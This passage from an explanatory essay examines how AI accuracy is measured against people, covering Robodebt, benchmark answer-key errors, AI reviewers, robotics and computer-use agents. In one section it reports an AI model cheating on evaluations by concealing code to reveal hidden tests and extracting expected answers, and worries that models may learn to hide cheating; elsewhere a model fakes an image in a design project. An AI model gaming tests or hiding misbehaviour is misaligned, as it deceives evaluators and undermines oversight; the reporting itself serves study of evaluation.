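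The rise in alerts doesn't by itself show how much accuracy fell, because the remaining patients were sicker on average and some of the extra alerts may have been justified. The model also had serious problems before the pandemic: a separate study at the Michigan hospital, covering 2018 and 2019, found that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while sending alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. Distribution shift made a weak model harder to use, and the hospital noticed because nurses were getting too many alerts. If the shift had made the model miss more patients instead, staff would have seen fewer alerts and might have mistaken that for an improvement.

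### Robodebt and MiDAS

In 2015 the Australian government began using income averaging on a large scale to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. The scheme, later known as Robodebt, took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. But benefits depended on what people earned in each fortnight, and many recipients worked irregularly.

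Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then claims benefits for the other half and truthfully reports no income. Averaging her $13,000 over the year gives $500 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden $500 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150 a fortnight (a simplified rule), the scheme calculates a debt of 13 × 0.5 × $350, or $2,275, although she owes nothing.

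Staff had used such mismatches before, but mostly as a reason to investigate, and they could get records from the employer. Robodebt removed most of that work. People had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips that were years old, and if they couldn't, the averaged figure stood. The government went from about 20,000 of these checks a year to about 20,000 a week. In effect, it treated its own estimate as correct and counted a wrong debt as a success if nobody managed to disprove it.

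Complaints led to corrections for individuals but didn't change the method. From 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed the scheme. Decisions at Carney's level of the tribunal weren't published, so other people with the same kind of debt didn't learn of them. An appeal would have led to a public ruling. The Commonwealth Ombudsman also investigated in 2017, but accepted that the debts were accurate given the information the department had. Internal lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful.

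Court cases finally stopped the scheme. After Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court, the department recalculated it as zero, which left nothing for the judge to decide. A second claimant, Deanna Amato, continued her case, and in November 2019 the government conceded that her debt wasn't valid. That month the government stopped relying on averaging alone, and the following year it announced refunds. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "crude and cruel".

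Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with MiDAS, a system it introduced in October 2013 to detect fraud. MiDAS also spread people's earnings evenly, in this case over the weeks of a quarter, and flagged mismatches with their claims. It then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person had stopped checking after finding work. If the person didn't reply within about ten days, MiDAS could record a finding of fraud without staff looking at the case. The penalty was four times the disputed amount, plus interest.

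Many people learned they had been accused only when the state took money from their wages or tax refunds, often after the appeal deadline had passed. The agency therefore received few appeals compared with the number of mistakes, so judging the system by appeals alone would have made it seem far more accurate than it was. Claimants sued in federal court in April 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings later that year.

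The state then reviewed the old cases by hand. It could have done this with a small random sample in the first months. It had to reverse 85% of about 40,000 fully automated findings. Staff had been involved in deciding about 22,600 other cases, and 44% of those findings were wrong too.

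## How are errors found once the machine is better than its checkers?

Michigan's staff could reverse MiDAS's fraud findings because they judged the cases better than the software did. When a system makes fewer errors than the people checking it, a disagreement no longer suggests that the system is wrong. Engineers then need a source of correct answers that doesn't depend on human judgement, or an easy way to work out whether the person or the system is right in each disagreement.

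### When the answer key is worse than the system

Suppose the customs system improves until it errs on 1% of declarations, and its developers test it on 10,000 declarations that inspectors have marked as true or false. The inspectors got 3% of them wrong. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, the test comes out like this:

| | Label right | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 9,603, scored as correct | 297, scored as errors |
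| System wrong | 97, scored as errors | 3, scored as correct |

The system appears to make 394 errors, or 3.9%, but about three-quarters of these are the inspectors' mistakes. If engineers halved the system's true error rate, the count would fall only to 347, and chance could explain a difference that small between two separate tests of this size.

Errors in the labels can make a person score better than a system that makes fewer mistakes. An inspector who trained in the same office as the people who wrote the labels might make 300 errors, 200 of them on declarations that the labels also get wrong. The test would count her other 100 errors, plus 100 declarations that she got right and the labels got wrong, for an error rate of 2%. She would appear to make about half as many errors as the system, when she actually makes three times as many.

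Random mistakes in labels do less harm in training than in testing. A model that trains on thousands of similar declarations can learn the usual answer and become more accurate than its training labels. But if the inspectors consistently make the same mistake, the model learns it too, and no test based on their labels can reveal it.

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimates that 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors. Annotators checked a sample by hand and traced questions to their original source where they could. They found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined. If every error in MMLU were a wrong answer in the key, a score above 93.5% would suggest that a model had memorised the key. Fixing the questions automatically was difficult even when the annotators had recorded what kind of error each one contained.

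Errors in a benchmark's answer key can hide the fact that a machine has overtaken people. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed six physics benchmarks on which the best models seemed to do poorly. The table gives the average scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Benchmark | Original score (questions) | Corrected score (questions kept) |
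|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 26.5% (100) | 90.2% (87) |
| PRISM-Physics | 13.0% (100) | 94.6% (74) |
| UGPhysics | 83.0% (100) | 92.1% (82) |
| HLE-Physics | 47.3% (202) | 78.7% (116) |
| CMT-Benchmark | 61.0% (50) | 87.2% (49) |
| CritPt | 32.3% (70) | 87.5% (54) |

On the first three benchmarks, the physicists attributed 148 of 152 supposed errors to the question, the reference answer or the scoring software, and four to the model. In one case, the scoring software gave the model no marks for a rope tension of P/(3√6), although the reference answer, √6P/18, is the same quantity. Across all six benchmarks, 12 of 250 answers marked wrong were genuine physics errors, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*.

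The corrected scores are probably somewhat too high. On four of the benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions on which all of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts had been marked wrong, so they could not find wrong answers that matched a mistaken key. They also dropped 86 of the 202 HLE-Physics questions, and if flawed questions tend to be harder, the remaining ones make an easier test. Neither problem could plausibly explain a rise from 13% to 95%.

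In effect, the physicists used the model's apparent failures as a list of places where the key might be wrong, which takes much less work than checking everything. In the customs example, experts would have to re-examine 394 declarations instead of 10,000, and would miss only the three that the system and the inspectors both got wrong. The method needs experts who can recognise a right answer, even if they could not have produced it. Esposito and Zhang expect such people to become a bottleneck. In their model, writing a question hard enough to tell the best systems apart costs more and more as those systems improve. They assume this cost rises rather than measuring it, and they support the argument with data from micro1, a platform that recruits experts for this kind of work.

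### Why progress can slow past the human level

*Machine Learning Yearning*, Ng's guide for engineers, gives three reasons why a system is harder to improve once it has overtaken people. People can no longer supply labels that are better than the system's own answers. Engineers can't draw on their intuition to see why it got a case wrong. And they can no longer use human performance to estimate how much improvement is possible.

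The panel of customs professionals errs on 1% of declarations. If the system errs on 1.5% of the declarations it trained on and 1.7% of new ones, engineers know that it could do at least half a percentage point better on the training cases, perhaps with a larger model, and that more varied training data might remove another 0.2 points. If the system instead errs on 0.7% of the training declarations and 0.9% of new ones, engineers can't tell from the panel's result whether the 0.7% can be reduced.

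Ng advises looking for the cases that people still get right. A speech recogniser may make fewer errors than people overall because it handles background noise better, but make more errors than they do when someone talks very fast. People can still transcribe the fast speech to train it, and engineers can still work out what it missed. Ng writes in *AI Versus Human-Level Performance* that the goal should be to "raise, rather than beat" human performance, which is also why he wanted the phone inspectors to agree on a cut-off.

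Chess is an exception to this slowdown. Its programs kept improving at much the same pace after they overtook the best players. Nobody had to label their moves, because the rules determine who has won. Ng's argument applies where people supply the right answers, so it is important to ask what else could supply them in any given field.

### Outcomes, proofs and tests

Some predictions can be checked against what happens, as with crashes, tomorrow's rain and election results. Outcomes may arrive too slowly to be much use, as in cancer screening, or be missing for some cases, such as defendants whom judges jail. Sometimes a prediction can be checked against an old measurement instead. Sebastian Pios, a chemist at Zhejiang Lab in China, found that a model's predictions of boiling points kept disagreeing with a reference database more than 75 years old. He assumed the model was wrong, but when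 he went back to the original papers he found that the errors were in the database, according to Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers*.

In mathematics, a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. The checker verifies that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so it can approve a proof that no person would have found. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, some with Lean proofs. One concerns the number of colours needed to paint a plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour. The model proved that five aren't enough, which leaves six or seven, and the proof has a Lean version, according to the Russian science site N + 1. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians take it to mean, but that takes far less work than checking the argument.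 The News International notes that physics has only begun to use such methods.

Software tests take less effort and can be used for far more everyday work, since most programs have inputs for which someone can state the correct output. But the tests cover only those inputs, so a program that passes 500 of them may still fail on an employee born on 29 February.

### Agreement between systems

Engineers can find errors by comparing the answers of two systems that can both attempt the task. If each system is wrong on 100 of 10,000 cases and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on only about one case. Exactly one will be wrong on about 198 others, and engineers can find those cases because the answers differ. But if the systems give the same wrong answer on half of the cases each gets wrong, the comparison will miss those 50 errors.

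It is hard to find checkers whose errors are independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) had students at two universities write 27 versions of the same program, then ran each version on a million inputs. Several versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were unrelated. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) reported a similar pattern in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, and the more accurate models tended to have more strongly correlated errors. Agreement between two leading models is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and may get weaker as models improve. Self-play has the same weakness, as the Go programs showed.

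### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer can look for errors in work that has no outcome, proof or test to check it against, which includes most scientific papers, but the reviewer makes errors too. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) collected 91 errors from 83 published papers, each serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. No model found more than about 21% of them.

A year later, a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California tested 15 language models on manuscripts from a 2008 study. The manuscripts reported clinical trials and contained deliberate errors, such as a faulty procedure for assigning patients to groups. The 607 human reviewers in the 2008 study had found 27% of the errors. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96%, and even the weakest found more than half, according to the Polish news site Interia. The 2008 manuscripts might have been in the models'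 training data, so the team planted the same kinds of error in reports of 58 trials published in 2026. The top score on these was 99%.

This October 2026 preprint is good evidence that current models notice standard faults in trial reports, but the gap between 96% and 27% exaggerates their advantage over human reviewers. Nobody had asked the reviewers to list every error, so many may have stopped once they had found a good enough reason to reject the paper. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, called the comparison somewhat unfair because a model doesn't stop at that point. Some of the standards the models applied weren't yet in general use in 2008. N + 1 adds that two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, graded the reviews against a fixed answer key. The graders and the winning model all come from Anthropic, although a fixed key leaves limited room for favouritism.

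The models also reported faults in 14% to 29% of the unaltered control papers. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 manuscripts, 100 of them seriously flawed, and its AI reviewer flags 96% of the flawed ones and 20% of the sound ones. It flags 96 flawed manuscripts and 180 sound ones, so about two-thirds of its warnings are false. The true share of false warnings may be lower, because some of the unaltered papers probably did have faults. The most common complaint was that the conclusions went beyond the results, which is often fair. The answer key covered only the errors the team had planted, so nobody knows how many of the warnings about unaltered papers were false.

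The same model did much worse without an answer key. In November 2026 a widely shared post claimed that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) reports that the astrophysicist Paul Torrey looked at a few of them. The first was a claim that simulations of galaxies matched observations, which Torrey thought was perhaps generous, but backed by evidence and not an error. He also found the model's proposed correction barely readable, and thought it relied too heavily on one calibration that the field generally avoids. He checked too few of the 872 to estimate how many are real errors, but the person who made the claim evidently hadn't established that either.

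AI reviewers do better when a person can confirm what they report. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used a checker based on GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in published AI papers, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations. Human experts examined 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 263, or 83%. A reader who would have missed a wrong sign can verify it in a minute once someone points it out. But it takes an astrophysicist to judge whether a claim about galaxies is overstated, and astrophysicists may disagree.

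### Accurate at the wrong task

All these methods check a system's answers to the question its developers chose. If that question is the wrong one, the system can be highly accurate and still do harm.

Many American health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and use software to choose who gets them. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely sold product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. The software gave each patient a risk score by predicting their medical costs over the coming year. Cost was a convenient proxy for need, because sick people usually cost more to treat and insurers record what they spend on everyone. The software did not use the patient's race.

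The software predicted costs well. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, in part because they had worse access to care. The software therefore gave a Black patient a lower score than an equally sick white patient. More accurate cost predictions wouldn't have fixed this, because the costs were in fact lower.

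The researchers detected the bias by comparing the scores with measures of health instead of cost. A large teaching hospital gave them records on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, including diagnoses and test results such as blood pressure and blood sugar. At the score that automatically put a patient forward for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. The researchers then simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

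They also trained new models on the same data with different targets. When the model predicted total cost, 14.1% of the patients in the top 3% were Black. When it predicted the number of active chronic conditions, 26.7% were. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients nationally and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Changing the target to a combination of predicted health and predicted cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

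That one change greatly corrected the scores, though the comparison doesn't cover what happened to patients afterwards. The new target still relies on conditions that doctors have diagnosed, so people who rarely see a doctor may still look healthier than they are.

Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers, drew a general lesson in a 2019 *New York Times* column, *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*. He and Marianne Bertrand had once sent employers thousands of fictitious résumés of equal quality, and those with typically white names got 50% more replies than those with typically Black names. The study took months of subterfuge and gave them no way to correct the employers' bias. With the health software, Mullainathan's team could compare scores across tens of thousands of patients and test a new version on the same data.

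Mullainathan himself stated the argument's main condition, which is regulation with skilled auditors who can get at the data. The hospital's records made this study possible, and most buyers of such software have neither the records nor the staff to repeat it. Someone also has to want to fix the error. Robodebt's averaging rule was far simpler to change than any employer's habits, yet the government kept it for years despite the rulings against it.

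### When the system exploits the scorer

A system may get a high score by exploiting faults in the scoring rule. Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts lists, and the scorer runs the program on 20 hidden lists. If the model can find those lists, it can write a program that returns 20 stored answers without sorting anything. Training that rewards the score will reinforce this trick as strongly as a real solution, and a more capable model is better at finding such faults. Science News' *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* reports that authors can also trick AI reviewers into giving a paper a higher score.

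METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI systems' time horizons, detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested on software tasks with the same set-up. It counted as cheating any attempt to exploit bugs in the test environment or use methods that the task ruled out. In some tasks, the model revealed the hidden tests with code it had concealed in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's time horizon at a 50% success rate depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts.

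| How METR counted detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model can do, since it might have completed some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out removes several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative for a model this capable, so the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. All three estimates also count any cheating that METR missed as success.

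METR fell back on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research work. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR said the review hadn't changed its conclusions.

Engineers can fix each exploitable flaw they find in a scorer, as they would any software bug. Training the model not to cheat is riskier, because they can penalise only the cheating they detect, and the model may learn to avoid detection instead. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. It would worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, unless outside evaluators had deep enough access to OpenAI's internal systems to check whether the model had stopped cheating or started hiding it.

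## Which tasks do people still do better?

At the end of 2026, people still seem to be better at most housework, many long computer projects and open-ended research. Cheating and faulty scoring make it hard to say how capable the newest models are, but they can't account for every test on which people do better. People's leads are less certain than they appear from the usual figures, because some tests were never given to people and some published results are for models that have since been replaced.

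### Robots in the home

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's HAI institute, states that robots succeed in only 12% of real household tasks. The figure comes from BEHAVIOR-1K, a test run entirely in simulation. Its designers asked people which chores they wanted robots to do, then built 1,000 of them in simulated homes. In the 2025 competition, the best team's software fully completed 12.4% of its tasks and met about 26% of the goals within them.

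The index contrasts the 12% with a success rate of 89.4% on another test, RLBench. The difference mainly shows that long chores are harder than short movements, because RLBench's tasks are short and the software gets 100 demonstrations of each. The index takes it as a sign of how much harder homes are than laboratories, but both tests are simulations. Margondai and colleagues' comparison has no measured human baseline for the 12%. It sets the human score at 100% because people do such chores routinely.

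For physical robots, Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, assessed the evidence task by task in February 2026.

| Task | Best result | Does it work with new objects or places? |
|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | Over 99% reliable, according to roboticists, and in commercial use | Thousands of object types, but in a controlled building |
| Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | 95% accurate for an hour, about four times slower than a worker | Not shown |
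| Folding laundry and tidying | Reasonably reliable | Yes, in unfamiliar homes |
| Using a key | Part of a set of hard tasks with about 52% success on average | Not shown |
| Assembling flat-pack furniture | A robot positions planks while a person drives the screws | Not shown |

Factory results have improved since. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. But a company can arrange a factory around its robot, while a household robot has to cope with new pans, a different duvet and moved furniture.

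Physical Intelligence, the company behind the key demonstration, collected under nine hours of practice data for most of its hard tasks, so teaching a robot one task in one place doesn't always take much practice. Collecting practice data in enough different places takes more work, because the robot practices in real time, its hardware breaks, and someone usually has to reset the scene after each attempt.

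To show that a robot ruins fewer than one load of laundry in 100, engineers need about 300 loads in a row without a failure, by the same rule used for crash-free miles. At 30 minutes a load, that takes 150 hours for one version of the software in one home. Simulation is much faster, and when the Toyota Research Institute compared two approaches to training robots, it ran 47,000 simulated trials and only 1,800 real ones. But cloth, liquids and friction are hard to simulate accurately, so a robot that succeeds in simulation may still fail in a real home.

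Language models were trained on a vast amount of text that people had already written. Nobody has a comparable record of how hard people grip a wet plate, so robot companies have to make one. At AgiBot, a Chinese manufacturer, people remotely operate about 100 humanoid robots for up to 17 hours a day, for a combined total of up to 1,700 hours of practice. Waymo's cars gather experience while carrying paying passengers, but a household robot can't do the same until it works well enough to sell.

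### Long tasks on a computer

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests AI agents on 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim by reading the policy, matching receipts in an email account to charges at a bank, and finding the employee's details in an old report. Partway through, a new email changes the claim. The agent also has to ask the user about an inconsistency in the records.

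The scoring rule checks an average of 27 items per task. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, earned 54.8% of the available credit but completed only 20.6% of tasks in full, at about $72 a task. If each check had an independent 54.8% chance of success, the model would complete fewer than one task in ten million. Its errors must therefore cluster, so that it gets much of the work wrong on the tasks it fails.

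GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, and none that take more than 163 minutes. They could click, type and write code well enough, but they lost track of instructions, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed instead of asking the user, and skipped the final check. The agents spent less than 7% of their activity recovering from mistakes or repairing them.

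Scores have risen since June. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 completed 41.7% of the tasks in an August version of the test, according to Vellum. Steel's *OSWorld 2* says Anthropic had changed the tasks and the grading, which may explain part of the rise.

Companies often quote partial-credit scores, which are much higher than the share of tasks completed. OpenAI's 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra is a partial-credit score, and an agent from Simular earned 73.0% in partial credit while completing only 28.25% of tasks. In November, Anthropic reported 89.3% for Fable 5.2 on OSWorld 2.1, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). If that figure includes partial credit, the model may still have left many tasks unfinished.

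It is also unclear how well people would do on OSWorld 2.0. Two people completed each task while checking the test, so the tasks are possible, but we don't know how often one person would get everything right on the first attempt. On the original OSWorld, where the median task takes about two minutes, computer science students solved only about 72%. People were very probably ahead of a model that finished a fifth of the longer OSWorld 2.0 tasks, but they may not be ahead of the newest models.

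### Whole projects

According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the index tests AI on 240 real freelance projects that represent over 6,000 hours of paid work in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges count a project as a success if the AI's work is at least as good as what a paid freelancer delivered. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index came out. Less than eight months later, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

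People wouldn't score 100% on this test either. If two equally good freelancers did every project and the judges never called a tie, each would win half the time. Because ties count as successes, matching human performance would mean scoring somewhere above 50%, and Fable 5 was still far below that.

The gap was much smaller on GDPval, a benchmark of professional work from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks and graded the work. Margondai and colleagues report that these graders judged the best 2025 model's work at least as good as the human work on just under half of the tasks. GDPval tasks mostly require documents, while many Remote Labor Index projects require 3D models, video or audio, which probably explains much of the difference.

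OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 and said it scored 6.2 points higher than its predecessor on an internal successor to the test, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). This score compares Astra with an older model, so it doesn't show whether Astra now does better work than professionals.

Tests of apparently similar work can give very different results. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 75.5% on APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law, according to *APEX Benchmarks* by Mercor, which built the test. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports a top score of 12% on a test that also includes law and finance. Agents had up to eight hours for each task, and every model scored zero in law, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026).

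Part of that low score reflects safety filters, which held back two of the leading models in cybersecurity, biology and alignment research. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took the lead later in November. Neither the 75.5% nor the 12% compares models with lawyers or bankers, so neither shows whether the models or the professionals are ahead.

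Even very high scores on these benchmarks wouldn't mean that AI could do whole jobs. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents, and found that their tasks were well defined and fairly self-contained. Most jobs also require someone to work out what needs doing.

Some field evidence suggests that clients still need people to finish AI's work. Freelancer.com listings for correcting AI-made work rose by 87% between August 2025 and June 2026, to 10,760, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says*. The increase doesn't show that AI's work was getting worse, because listings would also rise if more clients used AI for a first draft.

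### Open-ended research

On RE-Bench, a set of AI research-engineering tasks, agents did better than people when time was short but worse when it was long. Newer agents can work productively for much longer than the ones tested, so this result is out of date.

RE-Bench also gave everyone a defined problem and a score to improve, but researchers usually have to decide what to test and whether a result means anything. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results.

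Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents fail, and other human researchers might also have failed to satisfy the original authors. A fairer comparison would have researchers and agents attempt the same questions, with judges who didn't know which answers came from agents.

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that over half of its successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. The figure excludes failed tasks, so if agents succeeded on 60% of such tasks, they would have finished fewer than 30% on their own. Agents still depend on people for work of this length, but junior researchers also need help with it, and the figure doesn't show that agents need more.

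### Why these tasks?

Slow or unclear feedback is a good explanation for why people still do better at research, where it can take months to learn whether an idea was worth pursuing. It also affects freelance design. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that credited GPT-5.5 with success on 17.9% of projects, while human judges credited it with 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive view of a bathroom, which a judge noticed only by opening the 3D model. But poor feedback can't explain why models misread clocks, because the right answer is easy to check. The best model in the AI Index read analogue clocks correctly only 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people.

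Rare situations help explain why homes are harder for robots than warehouses, but not why furniture assembly is hard, since every copy of a flat-pack shelf has the same parts and printed instructions. In the most advanced demonstration that Rivière and Denain found, the robot handled only one type of plank and still needed purpose-built handles for the last plank.

The results on OSWorld 2.0 are consistent with agents struggling on long chains of dependent steps, because even a small error rate per step adds up when agents seldom repair their mistakes. On the Remote Labor Index, though, success doesn't fall as tasks take people longer. Models still can't transcribe music well, although a skilled professional can do it quickly, but they finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. Working time is an imperfect measure of dependent steps, since an illustrator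 can spend a day on a picture without any one stroke ruining the rest.

Robots seem to do worst at tasks that combine physical contact with unfamiliar objects. Contact makes it hard to turn a key, especially for a robot that can't sense force. But warehouse robots reliably handle books and bags of sweets, and the Chinese battery maker CATL claims 99% success at inserting connectors on flexible cables, so contact alone doesn't prevent robots from succeeding.

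Judges still decide bail because of legal and social requirements, even though algorithms may choose better. But no law requires a person to fold laundry. A legal requirement determines who does a task, not who does it better, and governments can lift it, as American regulators in effect did for software that checks retinal photographs.

A sixth explanation, missing information, may account for more of the human lead than any of the other five. On OSWorld 2.0, agents scored worst on tasks where they had to work out facts missing from the instructions, reconcile conflicting records or notice a change. Google's AI co-clinician trailed doctors in consultations, where it had to find out what was wrong, but not on written questions. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen has no information about where the plates go. But this pattern is easy to see in hindsight, and it doesn't explain the human lead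 on clocks or music, where the picture or recording contains everything a person needs.

### A delay or a lasting limit?

Earlier lists of human advantages became outdated quickly. GAIA is a set of questions that are simple for people but take several steps of research. In 2023, people scored 92% and GPT-4 with plugins scored 15%. According to Stanford HAI's index, the best system had reached 74.5% by September 2025. In the same index, which has data to early 2026, people still led on the original OSWorld test, 72% to 66.3%. By June, Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5% on a revised version of that test.

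After models passed the original test, researchers replaced its two-minute computer tasks with 1.6-hour ones, and people again did better than the models. The original test had been used to measure computer use in general, but passing it showed only that models could do short, narrow tasks.

A plateau in one model's score doesn't prove a lasting limit. GPT-5.5 completed about 14% of OSWorld 2.0 tasks whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps, but other models did better on the same tasks. Flat scores over several generations of models would be stronger evidence, provided the test had a reliable answer key and developers kept adding data and computing power. Scores on the Remote Labor Index have instead risen more than sixfold.

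If a person can do a task with certain information, irreducible error doesn't prevent a machine from doing it as well with the same information. A lasting human lead would have to come from something the machine lacks, such as a sense of touch, private knowledge of a client or the legal authority to decide. Engineers can add touch sensors, and a client can explain what they want, although either may cost more than hiring a person. A machine can't gain legal authority just by performing better.

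If household robots fail less often in unfamiliar homes as companies train them on data from more homes, people's lead in housework is temporary, and how long it lasts depends largely on the cost of collecting that data. If the robots improve only in homes like those they trained in, engineers will need a new method. Physical Intelligence's robots can already fold laundry and tidy up in homes they haven't encountered before, which suggests that people's lead in those two chores is temporary.

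## What happens to people's performance once machines are better?

Machines have closed most gaps by improving, but a gap can also change because people get better or worse at the task. Professional Go players began to improve just as machines overtook them, although Margondai and colleagues write that AI is improving against a human baseline that "does not improve at all".

### Go players after AlphaGo

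Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, scored more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, the superhuman program that loses to the ring attack, as the judge. In each position, KataGo picked its own move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the professional's. The quality of the professional's move is

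100% − (chance after KataGo's move − chance after the professional's move)

If KataGo's move gives a 52% chance of winning and the professional's gives 49%, the professional scores 97%.

The quality of Go players' moves hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat a world champion in March 2016 and other superhuman programs came out in 2017. Players also left familiar sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, the first move in a game that departed from all earlier recorded games scored about 0.6 points lower than other moves. Afterwards, these novel moves improved by about 1.1 points and the others by 0.6, which almost closed the gap. Gains of this size are small for one move, but they can add up over the 30 moves each player makes in the first 60 moves of a game, the part the study covers.

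Go players seem to have done more than memorise the programs' moves. Quality also rose among the 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, even though by move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before. Players also replied better when an opponent departed from the moves KataGo would have chosen.

Every professional could learn from the new programs at about the same time, so the study has no comparison group. But performance had been flat for 66 years, so the timing of the improvement seems unlikely to be a coincidence. KataGo's ratings may also be too high for players who have picked up its style, but it is so much stronger than they are that most of what they picked up was probably good.

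Go players have unusually good conditions for learning from a machine. They can ask a program about any position and get an answer at once. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), an earlier study of the same change, reports that seeing a program's reasoning seemed to improve players' decisions. Players also have to compete without the program, so they have more reason to learn from it than a doctor whose software marks suspicious spots on the screen.

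### Colonoscopy with the software switched off

At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics began using software that points out possible growths during a colonoscopy, on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. They found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

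In the second period, the clinics could also take more patients from the waiting list because Poland had suspended its screening programme. They did 1,382 examinations, counting those with the software. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London argues in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the extra work may have left doctors tired or short of time. He also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a decline, but they had no record of how long doctors spent looking.

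The results with the software give another reason for doubt. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%. Earlier randomised trials had found that such software raises detection by about eight percentage points. If doctors had only become worse at working alone, detection with the software should have stayed at the old level or risen. Workload or a change in the patients would have affected both kinds of examination. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the earlier trials exaggerated the benefit, because the doctors in them may have become worse at working without the software.

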